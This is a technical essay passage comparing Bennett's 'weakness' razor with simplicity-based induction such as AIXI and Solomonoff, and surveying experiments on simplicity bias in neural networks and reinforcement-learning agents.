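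Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, sums this up in a rule he calls Bennett's razor: "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." Weakness depends on what a statement allows, whereas simplicity depends on how we write it. The statement "all things are blue crabs", his example, is simple but not weak. A long statement can still be weak, since it may assert nothing.

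### Counting what a hypothesis allows

Suppose we are learning to pick ripe mangoes, and there are four kinds.

| Mango | Full description | Ripe? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Market, soft, fragrant, sticker | Yes |
| 2 | Market, soft | No |
| 3 | Market, fragrant | No |
| 4 | Garden, soft, fragrant | We don't know yet |

Each word in the descriptions stands for what Bennett calls a declarative program, something that is either true or false of a given state of the world. The *vocabulary* is the set of programs we can use, here "market", "garden", "soft", "fragrant" and "sticker". A *statement* is any set of programs that can be true together, and its length is the number of programs in it. The *extension* of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, and its *weakness* is the size of its extension. If we count only the four full descriptions, to keep the example short, "soft" has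 a weakness of 3, because the descriptions of mangoes 1, 2 and 4 contain it.

A *task* consists of some inputs and the correct outputs for them. Our input so far is "market", which could be completed as mango 1, 2 or 3, but only mango 1 is correct. A *policy* is a statement we use to choose outputs. It is correct if, for the given inputs, it allows all the correct outputs and no others.

| Policy | Length | Mangoes it allows | Weakness | Correct for the market? |
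|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Soft and fragrant | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Soft | 1 | 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | No, it allows mango 2 |

The shortest correct policy is "sticker" and the weakest is "soft and fragrant". Both lead to the same choices at the market, but only the second allows the garden mango.

Bayesian learning often gives less weight to hypotheses that rule out little, because they spread their probability over many outcomes. For example, the hypothesis that a coin is fair loses weight after ten zeros. Bennett's policies don't assign probabilities, so what they allow beyond the examples doesn't count against them in this way.

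### Why the weakest policy should generalise best

In Bennett's model, the examples form a small task, called the child, which is part of a larger task, called the parent. The learner knows the child and picks a policy that is correct for it. The policy generalises if it is also correct for the parent. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely. His first proposition is that choosing the weakest correct policy then maximises the chance of generalising, and the proof has four main steps:

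1. All correct policies allow the same outputs for the child's inputs, so a weaker one must allow more outputs elsewhere.
2. If there are n possible outputs elsewhere, the parent could add any subset of them to the correct outputs, which gives 2^n possibilities.
3. A policy that allows k of these n outputs generalises to 2^k of the possibilities.
4. The chance of generalising is therefore 2^k / 2^n, which is highest for the weakest policy.

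Suppose there are ten possible outputs elsewhere. A policy that allows six of them has a chance of 2^6 / 2^10, or about 6%, while one that allows three has a chance of about 0.8%.

The second proposition is that choosing the weakest policy is also *necessary* for maximising this chance. A policy that allows fewer outputs than the parent requires can't be correct for the parent, and a weaker policy is more likely to allow enough. But a policy can allow enough outputs and have them be the wrong ones, so showing that weaker is better also requires the first proposition.

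### A problem with counting tasks

For the mangoes, n is 1, because mango 4 is the only one that doesn't come from the market. The formula gives "sticker" a 50% chance of generalising and "soft and fragrant" a 100% chance. But if the parent task is to pick ripe mangoes from both the market and the garden, the correct policy depends on whether mango 4 is ripe. If it's unripe, "sticker" is correct and "soft and fragrant" isn't, because "soft and fragrant" allows an unripe mango. If it's ripe, only "soft and fragrant" is correct. If these two possible parents are equally likely, both policies have the same chance of generalising.

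The same is true in general, because for any set of inputs a policy allows one particular set of outputs, so it is correct for exactly one of the tasks with those inputs. Every policy that fits the examples is therefore correct for the same number of larger tasks, however weak it is. This resembles the "no free lunch" theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that Solomonoff induction and AIXI avoid its conclusion by favouring structured problems.

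In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) credits Nora Belrose with pointing out that he had miscounted the tasks. He calls this a significant error and gives a corrected proof, which treats two tasks as equivalent if they have the same correct outputs, even if their inputs differ, because such tasks have the same goal in different circumstances. Weaker policies then have the advantage again, because they can produce a larger number of distinct sets of correct outputs.

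The correction changes what "all tasks are equally likely" means. In the example, it makes picking mango 1 at the market equivalent to picking mango 1 and refusing mango 4 when choosing from the market and the garden together. "Soft and fragrant" is correct for the first task but not the second, and the new count doesn't show that failure.

Bennett's formula does hold if a policy only has to *allow* every output that the parent requires, with no penalty for allowing others. There are 2^n possible sets of requirements, and a policy that allows k of the n outputs satisfies 2^k of them. For example, someone packing for a trip might want the bag that holds the widest range of things. But if wrong outputs are harmful, as in picking mushrooms, we can't assume that allowing more is better.

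Bennett defends the assumption of equally likely tasks as impartial. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that any other distribution would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. In his thesis, he calls any other assumption unnecessary. But the assumption of equally likely tasks is another principle of indifference, and like the earlier ones it depends on how we divide up the alternatives. Weakness gives an advantage if we count tasks by their outputs alone, but not if we count them by their inputs and outputs. Either way, the equal probabilities are a prior. Bennett notes that another way of choosing policies may do better on particular combinations of child and parent tasks.

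In a 2024 comment on Bennett's work, Gabriel Simmons raised a different issue. Bennett's tasks only separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, so it is not obvious how they cover problems with several categories, such as sorting mangoes into unripe, ripe and rotten. According to Bennett, Simmons also pointed out the solution, which is to add to the vocabulary a program that tells the categories apart. A correct output then includes the right category. This solution handles multiple categories but doesn't address how likely each task is.

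### When the shortest policy is not the weakest

Bennett's third proposition is that choosing the shortest correct policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for maximising the chance of generalising. To prove this from the first two propositions, he only needs an example in which the shortest correct policy isn't the weakest.

His example has eleven programs, named by letters, and six full descriptions. He compares two correct policies. The first, {z}, has one program and appears in two of the descriptions, and the second, {j, k}, has two programs and appears in four. But {j} alone is also correct and appears in five, so the weakest correct policy is also one of the shortest. The example shows that length isn't sufficient for choosing the weakest policy, since {j} and {z} are equally short, but it doesn't show that a longer policy can be the weakest. The mango example does, since "soft and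 fragrant" is both longer and weaker than "sticker".

Both examples count only full descriptions, but Bennett's formal definition also counts partial ones, such as "market, sticker". If partial descriptions count and every input has at least one correct output, the shortest correct policy is always the weakest. This is because adding any correct policy's programs to an input gives a correct output, which must also contain the programs of every other correct policy. Correct policies can therefore differ only in programs that every input already contains. Leaving out those programs gives a policy that is both shorter and weaker than all the others.

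This result depends on policies being lists of programs joined only by "and". If a policy can also use "or", a longer policy can easily be weaker. For example, "soft or fragrant" is longer than "soft" but allows more mangoes. Bennett's experiment used policies that could include "or".

### The arithmetic experiment

Bennett tested the two rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, with four bits of input followed by four bits of output. For instance, 2 + 3 = 5 can be written as 10110101. Each operation had 16 such strings, one for every possible input. Hypotheses were logical formulas about the eight bits, built from "and", "or" and "not".

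In each trial, the program chose one of the eight positions and deleted that bit from all 16 strings, and the task was to restore it. The learner received a random selection of the complete strings as examples and worked out the weakest hypothesis that fitted them and the shortest. A hypothesis counted as generalising only if it reproduced all 16 strings and no others. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer for the larger numbers because those trials took longer.

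The table shows how often each hypothesis generalised, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

| Operation | Examples (of 16) | Weakest | Shortest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% ± 3.9 | 10% ± 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% ± 6.4 | 13% ± 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 68% ± 10.6 | 24% ± 9.7 | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% ± 2.6 | 1% ± 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% ± 4.5 | 8% ± 3.4 | 2.0 |
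| Multiplication | 14 | 46% ± 6.1 | 21% ± 5.0 | 2.2 |

The weakest hypothesis generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest, which is an improvement of 10% to 400%. Bennett's 2023 paper and his thesis correctly report this as 110% to 500% of the shortest hypothesis's rate. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) and *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (2025) wrongly call it an improvement of 110% to 500%, which would mean 2.1 to 6 times the rate.

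Both ends of the range are weak evidence. The ratio of 1.1 comes from rates of 11% and 10%, a difference well within the margin of error. The ratio of 5 comes from a rate of 1% for the shortest hypothesis, or no more than three successes in at most 256 trials. The results for 10 and 14 examples are more reliable, and they show the weakest hypothesis generalising two to three times as often as the shortest.

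Bennett also measured the average share of the 16 strings that each hypothesis reproduced. The gap between the weakest and shortest hypotheses was smaller by this measure. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest reproduced 98% of the strings and the shortest 91%. With 14 examples of multiplication, the figures were 96% and 93%.

The shortest hypothesis was easy to beat. It succeeded 24% of the time, while someone who memorised 14 examples of addition and flipped a coin for the missing bit in each of the other two strings would get both right 25% of the time. One likely reason is that addition requires carrying, which takes a long formula in a language whose only connectives are "and", "or" and "not". In a language with an instruction for adding, "the output is the sum of the inputs" would be very short, and choosing the shortest hypothesis might have worked much better. Levin search had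 likewise succeeded in the maze because its language suited the task.

The experiment doesn't test the propositions directly either, because addition and multiplication are highly regular tasks, not a random sample of all possible tasks. The results show that choosing the weakest formula worked better than choosing the shortest for these two operations in this language.

### Why short hypotheses might still do well

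Bennett accepts that shorter hypotheses tend to generalise better in practice, and in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* he tries to explain why. His explanation is confounding, where two things seem to be cause and effect because a third thing causes both. For example, people who travel by ambulance are more likely to die than people who don't, mainly because serious injuries lead to both ambulance rides and deaths. Bennett argues that weakness similarly makes a hypothesis generalise and tends to give it a short form.

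Bennett begins with an unlimited vocabulary, which contains a separate program for every set of states. For four mangoes, that is 2^4 = 16 programs. One of these is true of mangoes 1 and 4 only, and it expresses "soft and fragrant" by itself. Every policy can also be expressed as a single program, so all policies have length 1 and length can't tell us which will generalise. He concludes that there is no objective notion of complexity.

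Real vocabularies are finite. Bennett cites the Bekenstein bound, a result in physics that limits how much information a bounded region can hold. Large vocabularies also take a lot of computation to search, because 10 programs can form up to 1,024 statements and 20 can form up to about a million. So a brain or a computer has single programs for only some policies and must combine several programs to build each of the others.

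Bennett argues that efficiency then favours giving the short forms to weak policies. Natural selection favours organisms that can adapt to many situations, and weak policies suit more situations. Engineers likewise try to make programming languages versatile. In his thesis, Bennett compares this to choosing 100 words for a new language. We would pick "hot" and "wet" before "sultry", because we can use them more often. If he is right, the link between simplicity and success exists because evolution and engineers have shaped our languages, and it would disappear in a language not shaped this way.

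This is plausible, but the supporting evidence is thin. To show that a finite vocabulary can produce the correlation, Bennett gives an example with two programs, a and b, that can be true together. The statements {a} and {b} each have one program and a weakness of 2, since each is contained in itself and in {a, b}. The statement {a, b} has two programs and a weakness of 1. But any two programs that can be true together would give the same result, because adding a program to a statement always makes it longer and never makes it weaker. The example therefore doesn't show that the choice of vocabulary matters.

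Bennett's thesis also compares the process to Huffman coding, a method of compression that gives the shortest codes to the most common messages. But a common message need not be weak. "Sun" is a short word that people use often, though it usually refers to just one thing. An agent under pressure to be efficient would shorten whatever it needs most, which would be weak only if its needs were varied. Sunehag and Hutter's method of choosing a language by reward works the same way.

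One could test the explanation by comparing short and long hypotheses that are equally weak. If weakness is the real cause, they should generalise equally often. The arithmetic experiment didn't make this comparison, because it tested only the weakest and the shortest hypotheses in each trial.

### Counting words instead of bits

Bennett measures a statement's simplicity by the number of programs in it, which is very different from Kolmogorov complexity. His measure is like counting the words in a sentence regardless of their length.

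This matters most for the claim that all policies are equally simple in an unlimited vocabulary. For the four mangoes, that vocabulary has 16 words, and specifying one takes 4 bits if all the codewords have the same length. With 100 states there would be 2^100 words, and specifying one would take 100 bits. Kolmogorov complexity takes these bits into account. On a given machine, a few of the 2^100 words, such as the one that is true in every state, would have short programs, and most would need close to 100 bits. So a policy that takes one word in Bennett's language can have a high or a low Kolmogorov complexity, and his result doesn't show that AIXI's preference for short programs is empty.

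Like Kolmogorov complexity, Bennett's measure depends on the language, but no invariance theorem limits how much it can differ between languages. A statement made up of a thousand programs in one vocabulary can be a single program in another.

### Weakness also depends on the vocabulary

Weakness is meant to avoid this dependence, but it only partly does. If one policy allows everything another allows, the first is at least as weak as the second in every vocabulary. "Soft and fragrant" allows mango 1, as "sticker" does, and also mango 4, so no choice of words can make it stronger than "sticker". But when two policies overlap and each allows something the other doesn't, which one is weaker can depend on the vocabulary.

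Suppose the garden also has a fifth kind of mango, which is hard and has no smell but has a sticker. "Soft and fragrant" allows mangoes 1 and 4, and "sticker" allows mangoes 1 and 5, so the two descriptions are equally weak. Now suppose mango 4 comes in three colours and mango 5 in three sizes.

| Vocabulary | Weakness of "soft and fragrant" | Weakness of "sticker" |
|---|---|---|
| No words for colour or size | 2 | 2 |
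| Words for the three colours | 4 | 2 |
| Words for the three sizes | 2 | 4 |

The learner has seen the same mangoes in all three cases, and neither colour nor size is related to ripeness at the market. Yet under Bennett's razor, the learner should choose a different policy depending on which words it happens to have.

Bennett replies, in effect, that an agent's vocabulary isn't a free choice. In his model, an agent's body determines which statements it can express, so the vocabulary is a physical fact about the agent. He criticises treating an intelligent program as separate from the hardware that runs it, which he calls computational dualism, and he sees AIXI's dependence on its reference machine as a symptom of this mistake.

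He also proposes comparing vocabularies by their "utility of intelligence" for a task, which is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. For the original four mangoes it is 2 − 1 = 1. Without the word "fragrant", we couldn't express "soft and fragrant", so the weakest correct policy would be "sticker" and the utility would be 0. Bennett's upper limit on intelligence is an agent that has the vocabulary with the highest utility for its task and chooses the weakest correct policy.

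This makes weakness objective for a given body, but the body's vocabulary still acts as a prior. An agent with words for colour and an agent with words for size will generalise differently from the same examples, and which does better depends on the world. With an unlimited vocabulary, the result depends instead on how many separate states the world has. If it has infinitely many, two policies can both have infinite extensions, so counting can't always rank them.

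### What *The Wrong Razor* adds

*The Wrong Razor* appeared in April 2026 and was revised in June. It proves that nearly any prior favours simplicity in some code, and it restates the case for weakness in terms that avoid some of these problems. The first version also argues that even if we agreed on a natural machine, the ranking of an agent's policies would still depend on the choice of machine.

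The paper defines weakness as the number of further commitments compatible with a correct policy, given the agent's body and its current state. It assumes that the requirements an agent has yet to meet are *exchangeable*, meaning their probability doesn't change if we swap one for another. This replaces the earlier assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Under exchangeability, choosing the weakest correct policy is Bayes optimal.

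For example, suppose there are ten possible commitments. Policy P is compatible with eight of them and policy Q with five. If two of the ten become requirements and every pair is equally likely, P can meet both with probability 62% and Q with probability 22%. A policy meets a new requirement by being compatible with it, so leaving more options open never puts P at a disadvantage. Bennett's original formula also holds in this case.

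Exchangeability is still an assumption about which futures are likely. Suppose one commitment, which only Q can meet, has a 60% chance of being the next requirement, and the other nine share the remaining 40% equally. Q then has a 78% chance of meeting it, and P has a 36% chance. Real requirements are often this uneven. An animal needs to find water far more often than it needs to do most other things, so a policy that secures water and little else may serve it better than a more flexible one.

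*The Wrong Razor* also brings weakness closer to reward. Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* treats outputs as correct or incorrect and leaves reward aside. *The Wrong Razor* uses regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done. It proves that the lowest average regret an agent limited to a fixed representation M can achieve, on a normalised scale, equals the weighted forgetting cost, K_ρ(M), which is not Kolmogorov complexity despite the K.

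If we also assume an independent prior over what will matter, the best policy based on M generalises with probability e^(−K_ρ(M)). The policy is therefore certain to generalise when K_ρ(M) is 0. The probability falls to about 90% when K_ρ(M) is 0.1, 37% when it is 1, and 14% when it is 2. This result relates reward to what a representation leaves out and does not involve program length.

For continuous quantities, where counting doesn't work, the paper proposes "μ-weakness". It proves that a hypothesis's μ-weakness stays the same when we redescribe the quantities, and that choosing hypotheses by μ-weakness gives the best worst-case result over the exchangeable possibilities. The first result matters in cases like the factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. One hypothesis might be that a cube's sides are at most 1 cm, and another that they are between 1 and 1.6 cm. By length, the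 first hypothesis covers 50% of the range and the second 30%, so the first is weaker. By volume, the first covers 12.5% and the second 39%, so the second is weaker. If we pick one measure μ and convert it correctly whenever we switch between length and volume, the ranking stays the same. But we still have to pick μ, which amounts to deciding which possibilities should count for more.

The paper proposes two ideal agents to replace AIXI. BAGI chooses the weakest correct policy for an agent with a given body, and UNAGI extends the idea across different bodies. Neither uses program length. Like AIXI, both are optimal only under an assumption about what the agent will face. BAGI and UNAGI assume that unseen requirements are exchangeable.

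## Trained networks and reinforcement learners: what has been measured

AIXI, BAGI and UNAGI are ideals that nobody can run. Most learning systems in use are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters to lower a loss or raise a reward. Nobody writes a Solomonoff prior into these networks. If they learn simple solutions anyway, we can find out by experiment where this bias toward simplicity comes from and whether it increases reward.

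### What random networks compute

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) begins with untrained networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 bits, one answer per combination in a fixed order, fully describes the function a network computes. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions, and the networks are large enough to compute any of them.

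Mingard and colleagues measure a function's complexity by compressing its string with a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method cuts the string into "words", starting a new one whenever it can no longer copy from what came before, and more words mean higher complexity. A string of zeros takes two words, 010101… takes three, and a random string of 128 bits takes roughly twenty. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes other measures, such as the number of operations in a simplified logical formula for the function, and these give similar results.

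The team then set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which functions came up. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the Lempel–Ziv measure, used in place of true Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed.

Many random networks still compute complex functions, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, and each has a probability of about 2^−K, so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If we picked functions at random instead, and could compress them perfectly, about half would have the highest possible complexity and another quarter would be one bit below it. Simple functions are therefore vastly more common among random networks than among functions picked at random.

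The balance is sensitive to how fast the probability falls. If it fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions of complexity 110 would have about a thousand times the total probability of functions of complexity 10, and a network that fitted its training data would usually do so with a complicated function.

### Which targets benefit

Earlier studies had found the same bias but couldn't change it much, so some other property of networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues found a way to weaken it. In networks that use the S-shaped function tanh, drawing the initial parameters from a wider bell curve makes complex functions more likely. They compared standard deviations of 1 and 8. Even at 8, the simplest functions have about 10^25 times the average probability, but this isn't enough to offset the much larger number of complex ones.

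They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set. On simple targets, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer mistakes. Its most common solution was usually simpler than the target, while the other network's solutions were usually more complex than the target. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. A third learner, which picked at random among the functions that fit the training set, did no better than chance on any target.

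The "no free lunch" theorem implies that all three learners have the same average error over all possible targets. Losses on complex targets must therefore offset the gains on simple ones, but there are so many complex targets that the average loss on each is tiny.

Widening the bell curve changes more than simplicity, since it also pushes the network into a "chaotic" regime. But as a further check, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that good functions of that complexity would fit the training data. The result closely predicted how complex the trained networks' solutions would be, for both networks and three targets. So in this small system the preference for simplicity existed before training, and training mostly selected functions that fitted the data.

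Networks with a weaker bias also made more errors on images, both in MNIST (handwritten digits) and in CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Making the MNIST task more complex by corrupting 25% or 50% of the training labels shrank the difference between the networks.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that choosing a network's bias for accuracy does not always make it favour simple functions. The study used a learning procedure to design the activation function, the small non-linear step inside each unit of a network, to suit each task. On image tasks, the procedure produced almost the same functions that engineers already use, which favour simplicity. On tables of data, regression and some algorithmic tasks, it produced functions that favoured more complex solutions and performed better.

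The amount of training data also affects which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a compressor that minimises the combined length of two descriptions, one of its rule and one of the data that the rule fails to predict. A network might recognise cows by the grass behind them, because that rule is simple and usually works. With more photographs, the description of the errors can grow long enough to justify a more complex rule about the animal itself. But if the complex rule relies on something that changes in new surroundings, having less data can help by keeping the network from learning it. In their tests, networks adopted features in the same order as the best compressors of this kind.

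### Why next-token loss is a code length

Language models and similar networks learn by predicting the next item, or token, in a sequence. After training, they can often learn a new task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) argues that training on next-token loss makes in-context learners favour simple models, although the loss has no term for simplicity.

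Their argument uses prequential coding, a way of compressing data with a learner. The sender and the receiver both have the same learner. It predicts the first item, and the sender encodes the item using those predictions. Both then train the learner on that item, use it to encode the second item, and so on. An item to which the learner gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the length of the code for data d₁ to d_N is

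L = Σ −log₂ p(dᵢ given d₁ … dᵢ₋₁) = −log₂ p(d₁ … d_N)

The sum is also the total log loss from predicting each item in turn. The two quantities are identical, so whatever lowers one lowers the other. (The second equality holds if the learner's predictions define a single probability for the whole sequence, as a language model's do.)

In the example of the ten zeros, a simple learner estimates the chance of another zero as (zeros so far + 1) / (items so far + 2), which gives 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, up to 10/11. The product is 1/11, so the code takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. After all ten zeros, the learner's final model gives zero a probability of 11/12, and this model would encode the data in about 1.3 bits. The code takes the other 2.2 bits because the learner had to learn the model along the way. A learner that needs fewer examples to reach a good model uses fewer of these extra bits.

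Elmoznino and colleagues interpret the total as training error plus the complexity of the model that the network infers from its context. This interpretation is less exact than the identity. The receiver needs the learner, T, as well as the code, so the upper bound on the complexity of the data, K(D), is L + K(T) rather than the code length L alone. A learner with the data built in would have zero loss without having found any pattern in the data. Elmoznino and colleagues address this by training one network on many different datasets, so that it can't just memorise one.

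The models that the network infers are then simple *relative to the network*, which in effect serves as the reference machine. Suppose every training task uses one of two functions, equally often, and each function takes a million bits to describe. A network that has stored both needs only about one bit of evidence to tell them apart, so each function is simple relative to that network. Lowering the loss therefore favours models that are common in the training tasks, and these models have short programs only if the tasks themselves have short programs.

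### Why the identity fails for other rewards

The derivation works because log loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, which can serve as the length of a codeword. If reward is negative log loss, maximising reward is the same as minimising code length.

Most rewards aren't like this. If a predictor earns 1 for each correct guess, it earns the same reward whether it gives the right bit a probability of 51% or 99% every time, but its code for 1,000 bits takes about 971 bits in the first case and about 14 in the second. Adding 5 to the reward in every cycle of a fixed lifetime raises the total without changing the best policy or shortening its description. An agent's actions also affect which data it sees, and it may earn a high reward by staying where everything is easy to predict.

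Sunehag and Hutter turn rewards into code lengths by giving more rewarding policies higher probabilities, so the lengths contain only information already in the rewards.

### What in-context learners do in practice

Elmoznino and colleagues tested their idea by training the same kind of network in two ways. One version had to use a set of examples to predict the answer for a new input. The other had to reproduce the answer for an input already among the examples, so it was scored only on fitting them. They limited the size of the network's internal summary of the examples so that the second version couldn't just copy the answer. The tasks included straight-line relationships, sums of sine waves and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight-digit codes.

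When given few examples, the version trained on new inputs was more accurate on new inputs than the version trained to fit its examples, especially on the harder tasks. The two were about equally accurate when given many examples. In a separate test with noisy cubic curves, the version trained to fit its examples used high powers of the input to fit the noise, while the other produced simpler curves.

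Here simplicity did result from training for accuracy on new data, with no term for simplicity in the loss. But the targets were simple formulas, so a network that learned to predict them well had to produce simple curves. The experiment didn't include a family of tasks with complex answers.

The right objective doesn't guarantee success, either. On Mastermind with plenty of examples, a separate network trained on each task by ordinary methods beat the in-context learner. OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 did worse on Mastermind than a baseline that just reported how often each answer had occurred.

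### Simplicity built into the architecture

Reinforcement learning with neural networks offers more direct evidence about reward. *SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) builds simplicity into the network's design by rescaling each observation using its running average and spread, giving the input a direct linear path to the output, and keeping the internal signals on a steady scale.

"SimBa: Simplicity Bias for Scaling Up Parameters in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measures a network's simplicity by giving it a grid of inputs and splitting its output into waves of different frequencies. Outputs dominated by low frequencies vary smoothly and count as simple. The SimBa network design scored higher for simplicity than the three other designs tested.

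Replacing a standard network with SimBa also raised the average return per episode on simulated humanoids and dogs. Out of a maximum of 1,000 points, the gain was 570 for Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, and 480 and 170 for two other algorithms. As the network grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, SAC performed better with SimBa but worse with the standard network.

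This shows that the design raises return, but not that simplicity is the reason. Lee and colleagues scored the networks' simplicity before training, because the changing data in reinforcement learning make trained networks hard to compare. They rely on earlier studies which found that networks that start simple tend to end up simple. The link between score and return is a correlation across a handful of designs, and the same components also make training more stable. The method of rescaling observations also had a large effect. Of the practical methods they tried, only SimBa's performed as well as rescaling with statistics computed in advance from expert data.

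### Simplicity added to the objective

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, left the network alone and changed what the agent maximises, to

reward − α × complexity

where the complexity is that of the agent's recent actions. In most of their tasks α was 0.1, so the agent would give up 0.1 of reward to save one unit of complexity.

They built two agents on top of SAC. LZ-SAC measures complexity with LZ4, a compression program that replaces repeated stretches with references to earlier copies. SPAC trains a second network to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones, and counts predictable actions as simple. They tested both agents on eight simulated control tasks, with five training runs of a million steps for each.

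LZ-SAC learned faster than plain SAC in most tasks, often ended with a higher return, and at worst matched it. Halving the bonus SAC normally gets for acting at random didn't close the gap, so LZ-SAC's lead wasn't just due to acting less randomly. SPAC found even more compressible behaviour, for instance holding one joint still and switching others between two extremes, but the extra simplicity didn't always bring more reward. SPAC did best on two tasks but earned only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the hopping, running and walking tasks.

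Another of their tests suggests why compressibility helped. After a trained agent had chosen the first 15 actions, the compression program chose the rest by favouring whatever took the fewest bits to encode. The program had no information about the reward, yet on running and walking it did much better than priors that ignored earlier actions. Running and walking consist of repeated movements, so a preference for repetition suits them, but it would not suit a task that required a different movement at every step.

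Later work has added simplicity to the objective in other ways. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards trajectories whose parts predict one another. Its agents moved in regular cycles, and their recorded movements compressed to smaller files than those of the comparison agents. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) penalises action sequences that remain unpredictable once the states are known, and reports simpler and more consistent behaviour than earlier methods. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate a network's output by polynomials and penalise high degrees. They found that this consistently improved generalisation, including in reinforcement learning.

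### Training on reward alone

In all of these studies, the designers built the simplicity in. To show that simplicity follows from reward, we would want to see it appear in agents trained on reward without designers building it in.

The closest case is *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which used either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct examples to teach a new task to language models and robot controllers that already had general abilities. Both methods did about equally well on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. Among the many policies that solved the new task, reinforcement learning tended to find the one closest to the original model, although the reward did not favor closeness.

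The measure of closeness was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode one model's outputs with a code designed for another. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. An agent that learns from its own attempts will mostly be rewarded for the first answer. The closest policy that is always right keeps the 30 to 1 ratio and diverges from the original by about 1.7 bits. A policy that imitates a teacher who always gives the second answer diverges by 6.6 bits.

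This is a preference for staying close to the starting point, which may be very complex. We could call the nearest policy "simple" in a code built from the original model, but then the designer's choice of original model determines what is simple. The preference also brought no extra reward on the new task, though it helped on the old tasks, which the agent was no longer being trained to do.

The table compares the reinforcement learning results.

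| Work | Where simplicity came from | What was simple | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Architecture | The untrained network's output | Return up by 170 to 570 points on hard tasks |
| Saanum and colleagues, LZ-SAC | Objective | Action sequences | Return equal to or above SAC's |
| Saanum and colleagues, SPAC | Objective | Action sequences | Best return on two tasks, about 75% of LZ-SAC's on several others |
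| *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* | Objective | Whole trajectories | Most compressible movements |
| *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* | Objective | Actions, given the states | More consistent behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Objective | The network's output | Better generalisation |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Found after training on reward | Change from the original model | Similar results on the new task, less forgetting |

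AIXI uses a different measure from all of these, weighting hypotheses about the *environment* by their length. An agent's policy can be simpler or more complex than its environment. Chess, for example, has simple rules but requires a complex policy to play well.

### Is this Solomonoff induction?

A prior that falls as 2^−K looks very much like Solomonoff's. The preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) said that much more work was needed to tell whether the connections were "superficial or profound". The published version calls the arguments for the optimality of Solomonoff induction an interesting direction to explore. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a stronger connection by arguing that keeping a network's parameters small, a standard part of training, is already a very strong prior for algorithmic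 simplicity. It also concedes that the choice of programming language is the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory.

In his reply to Mingard and colleagues, Sterkenburg accepts that a match between a network's prior and a popular compression method is interesting and possibly significant, but only as a starting point. He thinks that treating this prior as a stand-in for "the" universal prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful", since every learner has some bias and every bias favours simplicity in some code.

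He is right that the comparison with Solomonoff explains little. The guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor come from dominance, which no network has. The two priors also disagree about particular strings. A million binary digits of π have a short program, so Solomonoff's prior favours them, but they contain few long repeats, so a Lempel–Ziv compressor can't shorten them much. The finding is still informative, because the match could have failed. Lempel and Ziv published their method decades before these experiments, so nobody designed it to match the networks.

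*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises a different objection, that much of the structure may come from the training data. Some researchers have taught networks to predict like Solomonoff's predictor by training them on the outputs of randomly generated programs. The paper argues that this result is due partly to the program generator, not just to the loss. The same applies whenever people select or filter a network's data.

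*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) compares description length with another measure of simplicity, the "learning coefficient", which describes how a Bayesian learner behaves as data accumulate. In well-behaved models the coefficient equals half the number of parameters, so it can be treated as a count of the parameters that matter.

### An experiment that would separate consequence from correlation

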